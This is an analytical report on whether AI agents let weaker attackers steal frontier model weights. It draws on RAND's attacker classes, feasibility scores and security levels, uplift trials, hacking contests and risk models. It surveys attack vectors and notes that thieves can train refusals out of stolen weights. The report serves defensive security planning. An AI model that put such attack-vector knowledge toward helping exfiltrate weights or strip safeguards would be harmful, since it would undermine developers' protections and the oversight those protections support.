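# Does AI let weaker attackers steal frontier model weights?

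## Weight theft, attacker classes and security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns from very large amounts of text and other data during training. They hold the model's abilities, and computers use them to turn a user's prompt into an answer. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of weights that a developer keeps private. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's limits. Theft is not an issue for open-weight models, because anyone can download, modify and run their weights. It matters most for closed frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

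The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US non-profit research organisation RAND. It lists 38 ways to gain access to model weights, rates how likely attackers of five strengths are to succeed with each, and uses those ratings to define five levels of protection. The ratings mostly describe human attackers with the tools of 2024. AI systems have since become able to do part of the attackers' work, so some of the 38 methods may now be open to people who could not have used them before.

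### What a thief gains

Most of a model's cost comes from producing its weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Using finished weights costs far less. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief also needs some machine learning skill and the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together. An expert can sometimes infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

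The thief also escapes the developer's supervision, as Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explained in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A developer can watch what its customers ask and train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can run the model privately and train the refusals away. According to Nevo, a stolen model loses value as it goes out of date for a country that wants to keep up economically, though theft might still put that country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For someone who wants to do one terrible thing with the model, it makes no difference that the developer has a better one a few months later.

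Stolen know-how is valuable too, but unlike a file of weights, it can't be used at once. RAND's follow-up report on the theft of training methods and designs, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a thief with a training method still needs the computers, data and engineers to apply it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the best models of its day leaked beyond recovery. It cited press reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024.

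### Size and online access

The size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and one terabyte holds roughly 300 million pages of plain text. An engineer can memorize the idea for a new architecture but not the weights, and transferring that much data takes time and gives the defender something to notice. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the weights directly, so the developer can keep the file in a few places and let everyone else use the model through software that only returns answers.

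Selling access to a model makes its weights harder to protect. A machine with no network connection would be much harder to steal from, but the machines that hold the weights have to send data out all day to answer customers over the internet. One proposed defence, egress limiting, caps the total amount of data that can leave the data centre. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody has stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever route they took. But a tight cap can also cut off legitimate users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) offers a partial solution, which is to compress the text that models produce. Text generally compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could lower the cap and still serve its customers.

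RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and almost harmless to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to those users. A model's large size also protects its weights less than it seems to. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could cut the time needed to move the weights out of a data centre from months to days.

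### How RAND built its inventory

Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national governments, and six worked in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats.

From these interviews and the published literature the researchers compiled a list of attack vectors. An attack vector is one distinct way of getting closer to the weights, such as exploiting a software flaw or bribing an employee. To enter the list a vector needed evidence of successful use in the real world, or a majority of the experts who commented on it had to think it new but likely, or several experts had to testify to uses that never became public. The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

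- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords (4)
- undermining the access control system itself (4)
- bypassing the main security system altogether, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights (3)
- attacks specific to AI systems (5)
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- unauthorised physical access (7)
- supply chain attacks, which go through the software, equipment or vendors that a company relies on (3)
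- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and candidate placement, meaning getting a hostile person hired by the target (5)

### The five attacker classes

RAND sorts attackers into classes by "operational capacity" (OC). Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in July 2026.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access at the start |
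|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access to the target |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access |
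| OC4, standard state operation | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND puts criminal groups and disgruntled employees together in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the defences only partly overlap. Nevo used a calculation to show why insiders worry security staff. Suppose a company has 50 employees who can read the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each one won't steal them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent.

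The headcounts in the table are benchmarks for capability. An operation belongs to OC3 if it is about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and a million dollars. AI agents (AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction) make this classification ambiguous. If one person's agents do the work of ten professionals, RAND's definitions allow an analyst to say either that this person has moved up to OC3 or that OC2 attackers have become more likely to succeed. Either way, someone with a small budget achieves what only a larger operation was expected to achieve under the 2024 ratings.

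### What the feasibility score measures

RAND scores the feasibility of each vector for each attacker class from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. These five rows come from RAND's table. The last column applies RAND's rule for turning scores into security levels (SL), explained further down.

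| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence first belongs in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws that the target has failed to patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |

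A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to its maker and defenders, so no patch for it exists. RAND reports market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million for one. That range fits the scores quite well. An amateur with $1,000 cannot buy any, an OC2 attacker can just afford the cheapest, and a crime syndicate can buy several or employ people to find them. RAND treats zero-days at scale as a separate vector because monitoring software and a second line of defence may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but one with fifty can often get through those as well.

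The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, roughly the security products and habits that any such company can get. A frontier developer should have better protection, so a 5 in the table does not mean an 80 per cent chance against OpenAI or Google. Where a vector targets a particular defence, the experts assumed that the victim has that defence. They also considered whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk, and they scored the most capable kind of attacker within each class.

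An attack counts as a success if it directly advances the theft and brings the attacker measurably closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Breaking into a company laptop with no useful permissions does not count. There is no simple way to combine the scores into a probability of losing the weights, because a real operation may need several vectors in a row, which lowers its chances, and may also have several alternative routes, which raises them.

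The score also covers only one operation, and there are many weak attackers. A vector with a 10 per cent chance of success scores a 1, but if 20 operations tried it independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because attempts on the same company are not really independent and one good patch can stop all of them. Still, AI that only made attempts cheaper and more frequent could increase the danger from amateurs without changing any score.

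RAND set the scores by collecting estimates from experts, showing them the provisional results and then bringing them together in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. The experts agreed most on ordinary digital attacks and on the three weaker attacker classes. Their opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and on what states can do. Access to zero-days at scale, though a digital vector, was among the most disputed.

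### From scores to security levels

Each of the five security levels corresponds to an attacker class. An SL3 system, for example, can likely thwart OC3 operations. RAND words the top level more cautiously, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. For each level, RAND also gives a benchmark that lists the concrete measures such a system would need at least. Every level includes the measures of those below it.

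SL1 includes measures such as multifactor authentication, access logs and commercial security software. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off laptops, and outsiders review the company's security. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats, software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, and two independent layers of security. SL4 includes four layers, hardware-enforced limits on output, and confidential computing, which protects data in the processor while it is in use. SL5 includes eight layers and, outside production use, storage of the weights on a completely isolated network.

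In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that a developer could now use proven technology to build an SL5 facility for running trained models, provided that it accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The report recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Stronger protections still need work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security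 services, as the paper discloses.

RAND assigns the defence against each attack vector to the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. Across the whole table, this puts defences against ten vectors at SL1, five more at SL2, fourteen more at SL3, eight more at SL4, and the last, military takeover, at SL5.

Under this rule, a change in what weak attackers can do can move defences to a lower security level. If AI raised the OC2 score for zero-days at scale from 1 to 2, the defences against them would move from SL3 to SL2, and a company with a complete set of SL2 measures would have a gap without having changed anything. Other changes don't affect the assignment. If the OC2 score for individual zero-days rose from 2 to 4, the defences would stay at the same level, since 2 was already above 1. But the attacker's chances would have roughly doubled, and a defence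 adequate against occasional success might no longer be enough. Defences against social engineering can't move to a lower level, because even amateurs already score 3.

RAND applied the rule flexibly. The researchers also considered how defences interact and how many layers a system needs, and they revised the benchmarks repeatedly with the experts. For instance, they cite large stocks of zero-days as one reason for requiring four layers at SL4, although the rule introduces that vector at SL3. They also say that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

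Developers have nevertheless built on the levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks, quotes one framework that promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for certain models. A note in that framework ties the promise to RAND's goals and principles, not to the concrete measures. As attackers improve, a company that promises to stop OC2 attackers has to strengthen its security, but one that promises only the measures listed in 2024 does not, even if those measures no longer stop such attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

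RAND warned that the scores estimate feasibility at the time of writing and that some might change substantially. It also gave reasons to think the scores were already too low, including that many state operations never become public and that new techniques keep making old attacks easier. An asterisk in the table marks the seven vectors whose nature RAND thought could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI systems. The two zero-day vectors and candidate placement have no asterisk.

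## How AI could make a weaker attacker sufficient: the arguments

RAND's attacker classes combine several things an attacker needs, including people, time, money and infrastructure. AI can substitute for some of these but not others, so how much it helps depends on which of them the attacker is short of.

AI can help a weaker attacker in three ways. It can supply skill that the attacker lacks, reduce the resources each attempt takes so that attackers make more attempts, and do things that no human team of the same class could do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, similarly separates wider access to skills, greater scale and speed, and autonomous action. A single AI agent may have all three effects, but each changes a different part of a risk estimate.

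### What AI can and can't replace

When AI supplies skill, it mainly replaces people the attacker would otherwise need. Someone who knows that a company has failed to patch a flaw can do little with it unless they can also write code that exploits it. An AI agent can write the code, run it, read the error message and try again. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that novices with an agent can now solve hacking exercises that novices with chatbots could not. How much this helps depends on what the attacker already knows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that an expert needs only marginal help with a complex operation, while a beginner may need AI for tasks that experts find routine.

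Cheaper attempts mainly make up for an attacker's lack of time and money. Human operators spend hours or days on individual steps of an attack, according to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that this scale matters more than flawless performance. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite a UK government figure of about £65 for one full AI attack attempt on a simulated company network. At that price, the $1,000 budget RAND assumes for an amateur would pay for roughly ten attempts, although no public model completed the attack in those tests.

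RAND notes that states build up tools and infrastructure and reuse them, so one more attack costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. An attacker who rents an AI model gets a similar advantage from the developer's earlier investment.

New abilities are harder to translate into people or dollars. Ten professionals can't read all the code that a large company depends on, or work on hundreds of targets day and night. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report by the AI developer Anthropic that a preview of its most advanced model autonomously found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. A team hired for $10,000 probably couldn't do the same, so RAND's headcounts may offer no equivalent for this kind of ability.

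The table below shows how far AI can replace each input.

| Input | How far AI can replace it |
|---|---|
| Expertise and headcount | Largely, for work that people do on a computer |
| Time | Largely, where agents can work in parallel; hardly at all where the attacker has to wait, for example for a hiring process |
| Money | Partly: the attacker spends less on labour but still pays for AI, equipment and bribes |
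| Attack infrastructure | Partly: AI can help to set up servers and tools but can't supply access that a state has built up over decades |
| Legal cover and intercepted communications | Not at all, because these come from a government's powers |
| Physical presence | Not at all, though AI may help to plan a visit or recruit someone to make it |

The limits in the last two rows matter for only some attack vectors. Tampering with hardware before it reaches the victim requires physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a lasting presence on the ground, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider beyond most amateurs. By contrast, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop but needs access to a laboratory to make a biological weapon.

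### The case that weak attackers gain most

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. The argument for this view is that weak attackers fail mostly because they lack expertise, which AI could supply. They have computers and an internet connection, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that most stages of an attack used to require skilled human operators. The best objection is that even with expertise from AI, a lone attacker may still lack the infrastructure to stay hidden for months, or an accomplice inside the company.

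The argument also requires that AI supply expertise that works against real targets, and there are reasons to doubt this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results from tests in which a model can read the target's source code don't reliably carry over to attacks where the code is hidden. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They conclude that AI does not yet create access where basic security is sound. However, this conclusion describes past attacks. It is hard to reconcile with the critical flaws in operating systems and browsers that they also mention, because a company can follow every basic rule and still run software with an unreported flaw.

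Weak attackers must also be able to get and use capable AI. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and can withhold their most dangerous models, and Zhang expects technically sophisticated attackers to be better at getting around such safeguards. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes underground markets that already sell ready-made AI tools, so one skilled seller can equip many unskilled buyers.

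Finally, AI seems likely to help strong attackers less than weaker ones in a single attack on a single target, because strong attackers already employ experts. But experts are scarce even in large organisations, and AI could let a state attack more targets with the same staff. By RAND's definition, the top cyber powers can each run standard state operations more than 100 times a year. If AI doubled that number, the feasibility scores would not change, since each score covers one operation. OC5 attackers also already have the maximum score of 5 for both zero-day vectors, social engineering and candidate placement, so only weaker attackers' scores can rise for these.

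### The case that strong attackers gain most

One argument for the opposite case is that AI needs supervision. Someone has to give models sensible goals, notice their mistakes and combine their results, and experts should be better at all of this. Zhang argues that technically sophisticated attackers can benefit from partial capabilities in ways that other users would not. Even a state-sponsored group that delegated most of an espionage campaign to AI had to check by hand for findings the model had invented. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* reports that this slowed the campaign and remains a practical barrier to fully autonomous operations.

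The main reason to expect this advantage to shrink is that models are becoming more reliable. A novice can also check some of an agent's work, for example by seeing whether a stolen password opens an account, but may miss less visible mistakes, such as setting off an alarm.

Strong attackers also have more computing power, better data and the staff to build their own AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), looking ahead to 2027, therefore judged that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. It expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. But those models may be good enough. If a criminal can rent a model that finds the necessary flaw, it matters little that a state has a better one, at least until defenders fix the flaws that the rented model can find.

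The last part of the case is about resources that AI can't replace, such as wiretaps, front companies and recruits inside the target. If AI makes expertise easy for everyone to get, attackers who also have these resources can finish attacks that others can only start. This is a good argument about attacks that need such resources, but a weak one about attacks carried out entirely through software.

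How much AI helps weaker attackers probably differs from one step of an attack to the next. In an earlier two-year forecast, the NCSC expected less-skilled attackers to gain most in social engineering, though "from low base". For moving through a network after breaking in, it expected minimal uplift for states and organised criminals and none for less-skilled attackers. The nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) show no consistent advantage for either weak or strong attackers.

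Whether AI helps novices or experts more also depends on how one measures the gain. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 10 per cent and an expert's from 40 to 80 per cent, the novice gains more in relative terms (tenfold against double) but less in percentage points (9 against 40). For protecting model weights, the more important question is whether the weaker attacker's chance is now high enough to worry about. Developers have mostly framed the problem this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, found that its members' risk thresholds focus on help for people with little skill and generally don't discuss how the most skilled groups might use AI.

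### One difficult step can decide the outcome

An attacker usually has to complete several steps to reach the weights and get them out. Suppose there are five steps, and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of four, given that the earlier ones worked, but only a 10 per cent chance of completing the other. The whole attack then has about a 4 per cent chance of success (0.8⁴ × 0.1). If AI raises the chance of completing the difficult step to 80 per cent, the attack's chance of success rises to about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). If AI instead made the four easier steps certain to succeed, the attack would still have only a 10 per cent chance.

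This reasoning underlies *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which proposes looking for bottlenecks, the stages hardest for the attacker. It uses experts' estimates of the relative cost of each phase in past attacks. A model that helps with an expensive phase deserves more attention than a model that speeds up one attackers already found easy.

However, removing one bottleneck may leave another in place. Suppose that one of the four easier steps has only a 5 per cent chance of success, because somebody has to enter a data centre. Before AI, the attack succeeds with probability 0.8³ × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.3 per cent. After AI raises the 10 per cent step to 80 per cent, the probability is 0.8⁴ × 0.05, or about 2 per cent. AI has multiplied the attacker's chances by eight, as in the first example, but the attack still fails about 98 times out of 100.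 A test that shows large uplift on one step is therefore not enough to establish that a whole attack has become feasible.

The physical step limits the attacker only if the attacker cannot avoid it. Suppose the attacker can also try a remote alternative to that step, which works 30 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the two works is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, which raises the whole attack's chance of success to about 14 per cent. Model weights used to serve customers sit on machines connected to the internet, so at least some routes to them need no visit to the building.

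Murray and colleagues use this kind of calculation. In their models, the attacker must succeed at every included step, but where a step offers several techniques, only one has to work. They acknowledge that this simplifies real attacks. For example, an attacker who has found a way to move from one machine to another may be able to use it again, so treating each move as a separate obstacle could make the attack look harder than it is. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that although attackers may need only one critical flaw, they commonly have to perform several actions, and defenders can detect them at each one.

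### Repeated attempts

Attempts that are easy to repeat are most dangerous when failure is mostly bad luck. In the earlier calculation, 20 independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, had an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

But the same 10 per cent could also be an average across companies. Suppose that 70 per cent of companies have no weakness that this attacker could use, and that each try against the other 30 per cent succeeds one time in three. A single try against a randomly chosen company still has a 10 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of twenty tries against the same company succeeds is 0.3 × (1 − (2/3)²⁰), or just under 30 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from the first few tries, because after five failures the chance that the company has a usable weakness has dropped from 30 to about 5 per cent, and the sixth try has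 less than a 2 per cent chance of success.

RAND's scores don't show which of these two situations applies, because each score combines the chance that the target has the weakness, the attacker's ability to exploit it and the attacker's willingness to go ahead. Two vectors may both score 1 even though persistence improves the attacker's chances with one and soon stops helping with the other.

The number of possible victims matters too. A ransomware gang can try once at each of 20 companies, and if their weaknesses are independent, its chance of at least one success is back at 88 per cent. Someone who wants frontier model weights has far fewer targets. With four tries at each of five developers, the chance is about 75 per cent, again assuming independence. It would be lower if the developers shared strengths, such as the same well-secured software.

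The 70 per cent can also change. More attempts with the same tools won't reduce it, but a model that finds new flaws can, and so can a software update that introduces a mistake. Failed attempts may raise it by warning the defender. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the NCSC found the attack activity of current models noisy and fairly easy to detect.

### Two ways to record uplift

Suppose AI makes one professional with $10,000 as good at finding and exploiting individual zero-days as a crime syndicate without AI. An analyst could move the professional up to OC3, which already has a score of 4, or keep the professional in OC2, based on headcount and budget, and raise that class's score from 2 to 4. Both methods give a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success.

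Combining the two methods counts AI twice. Crime syndicates use AI too, so an analyst might reasonably raise the OC3 score from 4 to 5. But if the same analyst has also moved the lone professional up to OC3, the professional now appears to have a chance above 80 per cent. That is too high, because the new score of 5 describes ten professionals with AI, while the lone professional with AI is only as good as ten without it. An analyst who reclassifies attackers should therefore keep the pre-AI scores, and one who updates the scores should keep classifying attackers by people and budget.

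Murray and colleagues keep the classes fixed. They first model a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. They try to avoid double counting within an attack. If poor preparation stops an attack from starting, they record fewer attempts. If it only weakens the attack, they lower the chance of success at later steps.

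Reclassifying attackers is quicker, because the old scores remain in use, but it treats AI as equally helpful for all 38 attack vectors. A professional with good agents may match ten hackers at finding flaws and still have only $10,000 to bribe an employee. Zhang instead describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication in using AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This is more precise, because an analyst can change one attribute without changing the others, but Zhang's tiers allow 12,500 combinations, too many for experts to score individually.

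Updating the scores avoids assuming that AI helps equally everywhere, but it means reviewing up to 190 numbers, one for each combination of vector and class. It also requires care not to count easily repeated attempts twice, which would exaggerate the danger. If an agent makes 20 tries during one amateur's several days of work, they belong to a single operation and raise its score, whereas if AI leads 20 amateurs to make one try each, the number of operations rises and the score stays the same.

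Similar confusion can arise when analysts learn from real attacks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used a coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. They conclude that the complexity of an attack no longer reliably indicates how sophisticated the attacker is. An analyst who saw only the traces of such a campaign might attribute it to a crime syndicate and leave the scores for weaker attackers unchanged.

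## Who gains most: studies of people, expert estimates and risk models

Experiments can partly answer whether AI helps novices or experts more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change in people's performance attributable to AI access. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't, and few researchers have done this for hacking. Most of the other evidence comes from hacking competitions and experts' estimates.

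### Trials with a comparison group

The main trial is RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. RAND randomly assigned 157 people to attempt cybersecurity challenges with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. It found no statistically significant uplift from AI. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and almost never solved the harder challenges.

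A result like this can't rule out that AI helps by a useful amount. If a trial split 157 people evenly and AI doubled the pass rate on a single test from 10 to 20 per cent, the difference would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten. RAND's trial also concerned attackers below expert level, so it couldn't compare novices' gains with experts'.

The models soon changed too. RAND later found that AI agents as of April 2026 helped novices more than chatbots had, so the trial is weak evidence of what novices can do with current agents.

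A biology trial shows more clearly what such a design can establish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had 39 laboratory sessions to complete five tasks. All could use the internet, and a randomly selected group could also use frontier AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models' strong performance on written biology tests did not carry over to novices' laboratory work in this trial.

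Biology problems that people solve on a computer may be a closer comparison, since hacking also happens on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on such problems as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models often did better alone than when novices used them, and the same happened in a hacking competition.

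### Hacking competitions

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 people who entered a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university, in which competitors solve self-contained hacking exercises and submit a hidden string as proof. The organisers wrote all 17 exercises for the event, so the solutions were unlikely to be in AI models' training data. Participants had a chat assistant built on Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 participants.

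The most common approach was to paste in the whole exercise and ask for a solution, although most participants had expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. They typically ran the code it suggested and replied with the output within half a minute, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of its suggestions.

Participants with more AI experience succeeded at 62 per cent of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27 per cent for those with less. The strongest players told the assistant what they had noticed and suspected, while novices gave it little context and often pursued a wrong idea for a long time. Some weaker players repeatedly asked for the full answer, which worked 13 per cent of the time.

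AI experience also seemed to make up for some missing hacking knowledge. Among people with little hacking expertise but plenty of AI experience, 64 per cent reached middling or high scores, while 85 per cent of people with neither solved one exercise at most. However, the study measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, and those in the more experienced group had each solved more than five, so they weren't complete beginners. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant helped anyone.

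During the contest, Tang and colleagues also ran four AI agents on the same exercises, testing each agent with three models. The best solved 12 of the 17 on its own, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. With the weakest model, the same agent scored less than a quarter as many points. Its developers later gave it occasional help on the five exercises it had failed, such as telling it to stop trying to run a program and read the code instead. It solved two more, enough for first place, although by then the developers knew which exercises it had failed.

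This suggests that who benefits depends on the kind of AI. A chat assistant works best for someone who knows what to tell it, but an agent writes its own instructions and runs its own tools, so a novice's lack of knowledge matters less. The cost isn't much of an obstacle, even for an amateur. But a contest leaves out much of what makes a real theft difficult. Competitors know that every exercise has a solution, don't have to avoid detection, and don't risk prison.

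Larger contests seem to favour experts. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 exercises run by the hacking-training company Hack The Box, the 120 teams that used agents under human oversight completed significantly more exercises than the 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that experienced teams gained a lot while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. At another Hack The Box event in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but the strongest human team still came out ahead, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

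These comparisons have a selection problem. People weren't randomly assigned to use an agent, and good hackers may be quicker to adopt one. Agents may therefore appear near the top of a ranking as much because skilled hackers choose them as because they improve performance.

### A risk model built on RAND's classes

Nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state intelligence service attacks a defence company, so Murray and colleagues combine data on past attacks with estimates of what AI would change. Their nine scenarios range from an OC1 amateur who sends fraudulent emails to an OC5 operation that steals missile designs. They estimate the yearly loss in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack.

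They calculate the chance of success by breaking the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In one scenario, OC3 criminals use ransomware against a small company. The attackers have to get in (60 per cent), run their code (50), gain higher permissions (70), find their way around (85) and spread to other machines (65). They then have to collect data (90), stay in contact with their software (90), get the data out (85) and lock the victim's files (80). Each percentage assumes that the attackers completed the previous step. Multiplying the percentages gives a 6.4 per cent chance of success without AI.

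These starting values come from police, government and industry reports, which contain little information about failed attacks. One expert reviewed each scenario. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks, Cybench, with 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. They asked experts how likely the attacker would be to complete a step with an AI model able to solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, giving estimates, discussing them and then estimating again.

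SaferAI, which developed the model, says in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that this took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the small-company ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

#### What the model finds

AI from late 2025 raises the attackers' chance of success in seven of the nine scenarios, the exceptions being data theft by OC2 attackers and espionage by OC5 attackers. The size of the increase is not strongly linked to the attacker's class.

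The number of attacks rises most for OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft. For data theft, AI increases the number of attacks but not each attack's chance of success. RAND's feasibility scores wouldn't reflect that uplift.

Murray and colleagues chart these two increases and give detailed ranges for the ransomware scenario as a worked example. The AI columns below show the simulated experts' estimates. The brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated results.

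| Small-company ransomware, OC3 | Without AI | With late-2025 AI | With AI that solves all the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of getting in | 60% (25 to 90) | 66% (18 to 93) | 77% (25 to 92) |
| Chance of gaining higher permissions | 70% (25 to 90) | 76% (18 to 95) | 82% (26 to 95) |
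| Chance of spreading to other machines | 65% (50 to 80) | 70% (45 to 86) | 71% (46 to 89) |

Multiplying the most likely values in the first two rows gives 2,000 attacks a year without AI, about 2,600 with late-2025 AI and about 4,400 with the stronger AI. But the ranges are wide enough to include fewer attacks than without AI. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is just as uncertain. Its most likely value rises from 1.6 per cent with late-2025 AI (range 0.4 to 15) to 4.4 per cent with the stronger AI (1.3 to 18). These values can't be compared with the earlier 6.4 per cent, because they are the peaks of lopsided distributions and the earlier figure is a product of single best guesses.

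The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes over ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance of completing each step, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70 per cent lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The estimated increases for OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft come entirely from simulated experts, so they may be too small.

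In the human estimates, AI also changes which step is the main obstacle, as expected from the earlier argument about bottlenecks. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that without AI, gaining higher permissions is harder for the ransomware group than spreading to other machines, but with late-2025 AI, spreading is harder.

#### Bigger targets

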